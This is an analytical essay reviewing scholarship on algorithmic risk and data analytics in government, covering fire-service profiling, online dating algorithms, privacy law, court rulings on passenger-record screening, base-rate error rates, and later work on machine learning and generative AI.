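The Fire and Rescue Services Act of 2004 organised British fire services around prevention and protection as well as emergency response. O'Grady's *A Politics of Redeployment* examines how fire service analysts tried to predict where fires would happen. They used MOSAIC, software that the credit-checking company Experian had designed to sort consumers by lifestyle for marketing. O'Grady interviewed analysts about adapting it. His doctoral thesis on the subject, *Governing Through Risk* (2014), was a case study of one regional headquarters, so other services may have worked differently.

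The analysts first plotted the previous three years' fires on MOSAIC's map of lifestyles. This didn't help much, because the fires were spread across areas with many different lifestyles. They then used what they called over-representation analysis, which compares each group's share of the population with its share of the fires. If a lifestyle group made up 6% of the population but had 15% of the fires, for example, the analysts would class it as vulnerable, and the service could send staff to those homes to fit smoke alarms and give advice.

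O'Grady argues that the analysis goes beyond correlation, combining data on past fires and data on potential lifestyles into a new "temporal register" in which a future fire becomes something to act on now. But the arithmetic is only the calculation of lift again, dividing 15% by 6% to get 2.5, and it counts only fires that have already happened. Predicting future fires requires the service to assume that groups with more than their share of fires will go on having them. The service could test that assumption by checking where next year's fires break out.

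The analysts knew the lifestyle groups were crude. One asked O'Grady to imagine a "little old lady" who lives alone on a fairly affluent street of newish houses and sleeps in the dining room because she can't get upstairs. MOSAIC would give her the profile of the whole street, so nobody would notice she was in danger.

To make up for this, the analysts consulted paper charts from investigations of fatal fires, which recorded, for example, how many of the dead had been smokers. They kept this information out of MOSAIC, which O'Grady thinks helped the service avoid trouble with privacy law. The Data Protection Act of 1998, which he cites, covered only living people, so the legal risk may have been smaller than he supposes. An examination of the software alone would therefore have missed part of the selection, which took place on paper and in the analysts' heads.

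O'Grady also argues, more broadly, that after the Localism Act of 2011 fire services had to justify their budgets by showing that fire was still a risk, so risk became a commodity they sold to central government. As evidence, he quotes a consultation document in which the County Durham and Darlington service warned that cuts to frontline services would reduce its prevention work. The passage shows a public body defending its budget, but it doesn't mention MOSAIC or any risk score, so the connection with the software is O'Grady's inference.

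Coleman finds a similar use of the future in Change4Life, a British government campaign against obesity that began in 2009. The study compares the campaign's adverts and planning documents with official forecasts. A 2007 report had projected that 60% of men and 50% of women could be obese by 2050, and a television advert then warned that without action nine in ten children would grow up with dangerous amounts of fat in their bodies. Coleman argues that the campaign brought this uncertain future into the present for some groups more than others, for example through cookery demonstrations aimed at Pakistani and Bangladeshi families in Bradford.

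### Human subjectivity

Sarah Widmer's chapter is about personalised restaurant reviews on Foursquare, a location app. As Roscoe describes it, users knew that recommendations from people like themselves would narrow their world to safe and familiar places, and they accepted this. Amoore and Piotukh write in the introduction that calculative devices shape people's capacity to decide in ways that people cannot fully know. But Foursquare's users understood this effect quite well, even if they couldn't have explained the algorithm.

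Lee Mackinnon studies online dating through the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which pairs men and women so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. She argues that quantifying the randomness of love is essential to making it serve capitalism.

Roscoe, who has studied the dating industry, objects that if a dating site's matches resemble the algorithm's, it is probably because the site's engineers built the algorithm into it. He adds that a stable set of matches may not be the best one for everybody, and that Mackinnon overlooks a hidden politics of gender. Suppose, for example, that Adam prefers Beth to Cara and Dan prefers Cara to Beth, but Beth prefers Dan and Cara prefers Adam. If the men propose, Adam asks Beth and Dan asks Cara. Each woman accepts her only offer, so both men get their first choice and both women get their second. If the women propose, they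 get their first choices instead. Both outcomes are stable, so whoever decides which sex proposes also decides which sex does better.

Roscoe thinks Mackinnon misses this on her "voyage through Agamben and Lacan". He makes a similar complaint about the whole volume, calling it "at times confusing and obscure". But he also finds it lively and insightful, and recommends it as a "fitting manifesto" for a sociology of unseen agents. The complaint is justified in the case of O'Grady's chapter, for example, which devotes several pages to temporal registers and only a few sentences to the analysts' comparison of percentages.

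Roscoe also describes a case from his own research on organ transplants. Surgeons had much more power to decide who received an organ before national allocation algorithms took over most of these decisions. He found that surgeons were often relieved to be free of this dreadful responsibility, and he wonders whether soldiers and generals feel the same. The surgeons' relief doesn't show whether the algorithm chose better. A patient on the waiting list might prefer a national rule to one surgeon's judgement if she could find out what the rule was. Wonga's applicants could not find out the rule applied to them.

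## What follows for government, privacy law and politics

Amoore and Piotukh doubt that privacy law would do much to help someone whom a lender turns down under a secret rule. They think the law's usual protections assume that somebody knows in advance which person, fact or question matters, whereas analytic software finds this out by going through everybody's data. This doubt is part of their wider argument about government, which ends with three conclusions.

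### Populations, kinds and decisions

Nineteenth-century officials often pictured a population as a bell curve, with Adolphe Quetelet's "average man" in the middle, and people attracted attention by differing greatly from him. Amoore and Piotukh conclude that analytics use no such curve. Their example is the "chain analysis" of American air security, which connects people through links such as "member of", "acquainted with" and "countries visited". Anyone may become of interest through such links, even a traveller of average age, income and habits whose flatmate once gave money to a suspect group.

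This describes chains of association well, but much software still measures distance from an average. Featurespace's ARIC compared each payment with the customer's usual ones, which in effect gives every customer her own curve, so software now draws far more curves than before. Claudia Aradau, a professor of international politics, and Tobias Blanke, who came to computing from political philosophy, found in *Governing others* (2017) that intelligence agencies search for anomalies too. They argue that the agencies now define outsiders as anomalies instead of as enemies or abnormal people, and they describe anomalies as isolated "dots", sudden "spikes" and "nodes" in a network. One technical work they cite is a 1969 procedure for finding outliers in a sample, which assumes a normal curve.

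Amoore and Piotukh also conclude that analytics turn differences in kind into differences in degree. For government, this matters most when a method moves from one field to another. A shop that is losing customers and an agency looking for terrorists can use the same software, and a score of 87 looks the same in both, but their mistakes have different consequences. A shop that wrongly expects a customer to leave sends her an unnecessary voucher, while an agency that is wrong about a passenger may keep her off a plane. Still, governments could hardly work without turning some qualities into amounts. A tax office treats £30,000 from nursing and £30,000 from selling cars as the same income, and most people would call that fair.

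Amoore and Piotukh finally argue that politics exists because people cannot resolve every economic, social and ethical matter. With analytics comes the promise of a world in which everything can be decided. Suppose a health authority has to close one of two hospitals. Software can forecast how many patients each would treat, but it cannot decide how much further rural patients should travel so that city patients wait less. Amoore and Piotukh fear that officials will think the forecast settles the question, and they want critics to keep pointing out the "material, contingent and fallible processes" behind it. The fear is reasonable, though their fieldwork among vendors cannot show how often officials make this mistake.

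### The case against the usual protections

The privacy argument starts from knowledge discovery. If software generates its questions from the data, nobody can name the person or pattern of interest until the analysis has run. Amoore and Piotukh then consider the protections that critics of data mining favoured. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wanted information to flow only in ways that fit the context in which people gave it, so that what a patient tells a support group does not end up in a marketing file. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued for deleting old data, an idea better known as the right to be forgotten. Others wanted analysts to examine only specified people and run only queries defined in advance.

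All these proposals assume that something is known beforehand, whether a context, an individual or a question. But Amoore and Piotukh argue that analytics keep only positions and the strength of associations, and work without the context or the person. They conclude that appeals to context and deletion gain "little purchase", and that the emphasis on preset queries "entirely misunderstands" how analytics work.

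The argument is most persuasive about deletion. In the online shop example, 20,800 orders included a novel and 5,000 of those also included a music download. If the shop erases the record of one woman who bought both, the confidence of the rule her order helped to produce falls from 24.038% to 24.035%. The shop will go on making the same recommendation to everybody else, and to her if she comes back for the novel.

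ARIC, by contrast, does depend on records of individuals. Deleting a customer's past would remove the profile used to assess her next payment.

Amoore and Piotukh show only that the software runs without context. Nissenbaum's demand applies to the people who pass data on, and rules can restrict them even if the software does not need context. For example, a rule against using epilepsy patients' posts for market research would have kept those posts out of Alpharm's program, whatever the program did to context afterwards.

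The starting premise is also doubtful for some of the surveillance that prompted the debate. In *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, Aradau and Blanke (2015) report the view of Edward Felten, a computer scientist and critic of the National Security Agency, that the agency's typical algorithms help to substantiate an analyst's existing suspicion and seldom find new suspects. The analyst starts from a phone number under surveillance and follows its contacts outwards, one "hop" at a time. In that case the agency does know whom it is interested in, at least to begin with, and a court could limit the phone numbers it starts from and the hops it takes. Felten also argued that fewer hops give better results.

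### Statistics and the size of the haystack

Amoore and Piotukh call knowledge discovery a break with "statistical notions" of what is interesting. But two of its measures, support and confidence, are ordinary statistics. Support is a frequency, and confidence estimates a conditional probability. Amoore and Piotukh can reply that the break is in where the hypothesis comes from.

That reply is fair, but it makes traditional statistical testing more necessary. Suppose a program tries 100,000 worthless rules, each with one chance in 1,000 of looking strong by luck. About 100 will look strong. If an analyst then tests those 100 on fresh records, probably none will pass. A regulator could require this test without knowing in advance what the program would find.

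Because analytics need large amounts of data, courts can also restrain them by restricting collection. In May 2015 an American appeals court ruled that the section of the Patriot Act the government had relied on did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records. The ruling addressed the supply of data but not the algorithms.

An example Aradau and Blanke take from a data-mining textbook shows how much quantity can matter. In it, analysts track a billion people for 1,000 days and treat any two as suspicious if they have stayed in the same hotel at the same time more than once. The textbook assumes that each person stays in a hotel one day in 100, choosing at random from 100,000 hotels, and that nobody is conspiring.

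On any given day, the chance that two particular people are both in hotels is one in 10,000, and the chance that they are in the same one is one in a billion. The chance of this happening on two particular days is one in 10^18. There are about 5 × 10^17 pairs of people and 5 × 10^5 pairs of days, so the expected number of suspicious pairs is:

5 × 10^17 × 5 × 10^5 ÷ 10^18 = 250,000

All of them are innocent. If the analysts kept records for 2,000 days instead, the same rule would produce about a million such pairs, so the extra data alone would quadruple the number of people under suspicion. Changing the rule also has a large effect. If the analysts required three shared stays instead of two, the expected number of coincidences over 1,000 days would fall to about 0.08, so there would probably be none. But they would also miss any conspirators who met only twice.

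Aradau and Blanke give data more weight than this example warrants. They conclude that data have become more important than algorithms, citing a remark by Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, that Google does not necessarily have better algorithms than everybody else, only more data. Their own article gives a reason to doubt this conclusion in security work. Web pages repeat common words many times, which helps a search engine, but terrorist plots are rare, and more records of ordinary behaviour reveal little about them.

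### What courts have required

Under a European Union directive of 2016, airlines send passenger records to national police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". A Belgian rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the police cannot use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had picked out a passenger, which could deprive her of an effective remedy. They also barred the police from keeping a passenger's records for longer than six months without some objective sign of risk.

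Because the judges understood that learning software generates its own criteria, they imposed the kind of limit that Amoore and Piotukh thought misconceived. The ruling may still allow knowledge discovery. A police unit could mine old records in January, have an officer choose one of the resulting rules, and apply it unchanged from February. The officer would have fixed the criterion in advance, even though it came from other people's data.

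Belgium's Constitutional Court, which had referred the case, annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled in February 2023 on police data-analysis platforms in Hesse and Hamburg. It held that analysing data the police already have can intrude on people's rights further than collecting it did, and that the seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the method of analysis. This legal test is close to Amoore and Piotukh's thesis.

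### The missing error rates

Much of the evidence in *Life beyond big data* comes from vendors' events and brochures, and the article gives no error rates. A border system shows why error rates matter. Suppose that 10 million people travel, 100 of them are of real interest, and the system flags 90% of those 100 and only 0.1% of everybody else. It would flag 90 people of interest and about 10,000 others.

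| Hypothetical travellers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Of interest | 90 | 10 |
| Everybody else | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Officers would have about 10,090 people to question, and fewer than one in 100 of them would be of interest. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99.9% of travellers correctly, although a system that flagged nobody would classify 99.999% correctly.

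Real figures are hard to find, but the Court of Justice cited some from the European Commission. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six matches from the automated processing of passenger records. Figures like these would have supported Amoore and Piotukh's appeal to fallibility much better than the sales talk they quote.

Aradau and Blanke make a related complaint about critical scholarship in general. They argue that many critics have accepted security officials' claim that big data is a revolution, although its methods are mostly old and their limits well known. They warn that critics who ignore those methods may "critique only the science fiction of security analytics". Neither this article nor *Governing others* cites *Life beyond big data*, though both cite other work by Amoore. The complaint fits Amoore and Piotukh only in part, since they read computer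 scientists and reject the slogan n=all. It does apply to their claim of a "significant break". In *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), Aradau and Blanke claim only a "distinctive, but not radically rupturing transformation", which the history of printed numbers supports better than a break.

### Amoore on machine learning

Amoore has since given a later date for the shift from rules written by engineers to rules generated by software. Amoore and Piotukh (2015) treated Rakesh Agrawal's work as an example of software that generates its own rules. In *Machine learning political orders*, Amoore (2022) places the association rules of his homeland-security models in an older order, in which engineers decided what was interesting and wrote it down. She quotes Agrawal saying of a website in Pakistan that the characteristics of interest "are written into the rules".

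On this account, the new development is deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from examples which features to use. In image recognition, one layer typically detects edges, the next detects arrangements of edges, and later ones detect parts of objects, without an engineer specifying any of these features. Amoore writes that in such systems "there are no criteria as such". Deep learning is a better candidate for the break that she and Piotukh announced, but this implies that they announced it too early.

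Amoore is pessimistic about correcting these systems through the courts. In 2020, after a challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, the British Home Office agreed to stop using nationality to sort visa applications by risk. Amoore argues that a machine learning model could reproduce the discrimination from an applicant's travel, family relationships and time abroad. That is plausible, because such details often correlate with nationality, but she infers it from how these models work in general and reports no test of the visa tool.

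Amoore's article appeared four months before the ruling on passenger data. Both she and the judges noted that learning systems have no fixed criteria. Amoore saw this as a reason why removing a discriminatory input would not be enough, while the judges saw it as a reason to exclude such systems altogether.

In *A world model*, Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) examine generative AI. A generative model estimates the probability distribution behind its training data and samples from it to produce new text or images. To do this, it compresses the data into a "latent space", an internal representation with fewer dimensions. Amoore and colleagues disagree with critics who had dismissed the result as a blurry copy of the world. They argue that compression can "never be simply a reduction or distortion", because it also creates relations that no single record contained.

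They give an example from GPT-3, an early language model. Given the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, it completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", without any instruction to give nationalities. Deleting a nationality field may therefore not stop a model from using nationality. However, GPT-3's training data presumably included text about Curie, and a model trained on nothing about a visa applicant would need other clues to their nationality.

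Language models now use an "attention" mechanism, which relates each word to the others in a passage, however far apart they are, so they do not have to strip out context as Alpharm's software did. The 2015 account's idea that software selects still holds, because attention gives some words more weight than others. The statistical population also returns, as a distribution with too many dimensions to draw.

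Image models that generate faces strengthen the argument about deletion. Such a model can produce a face that lies between the faces it learned from and, according to Amoore and colleagues, "cannot be traced back to any specific data element". If that face contributes to a discriminatory result, there may be no single record to correct or erase.

Their account of how such models narrow political choice is less well supported. They describe a demonstration video by the software company Palantir, in which a military operator asks a language model for three ways to target enemy equipment and the model lists an air strike, long-range artillery and a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues ask what distribution a model would have to learn before it suggested de-escalation. But the operator asked only for ways to target the equipment, so the request itself excluded de-escalation. The example also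 comes from a vendor's demonstration, the kind of evidence that weakened the 2015 article.

Amoore and colleagues give firmer examples of government interest in generative models. In 2023 the Home Office invited developers to a three-day "hackathon" on the asylum backlog, which aimed to find trends in thousands of hours of past interviews. The Cabinet Office later tested a tool for drafting answers to parliamentary questions. They argue that if ministers use a generative model when deciding whether to close a hospital, the model will already have shaped the choices in front of them.

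Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that text written by a language model has since entered a British act of Parliament. In April 2025, officials who work on AI in government were amused to read that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to use AI to write laws, because they knew Britain had already done so. Dunn does not establish that the model decided what the act would do, and Parliament could have amended or rejected the text like any other. But the officials chose not to make the model's use public, so hardly anyone in Parliament could have asked which words it had written.
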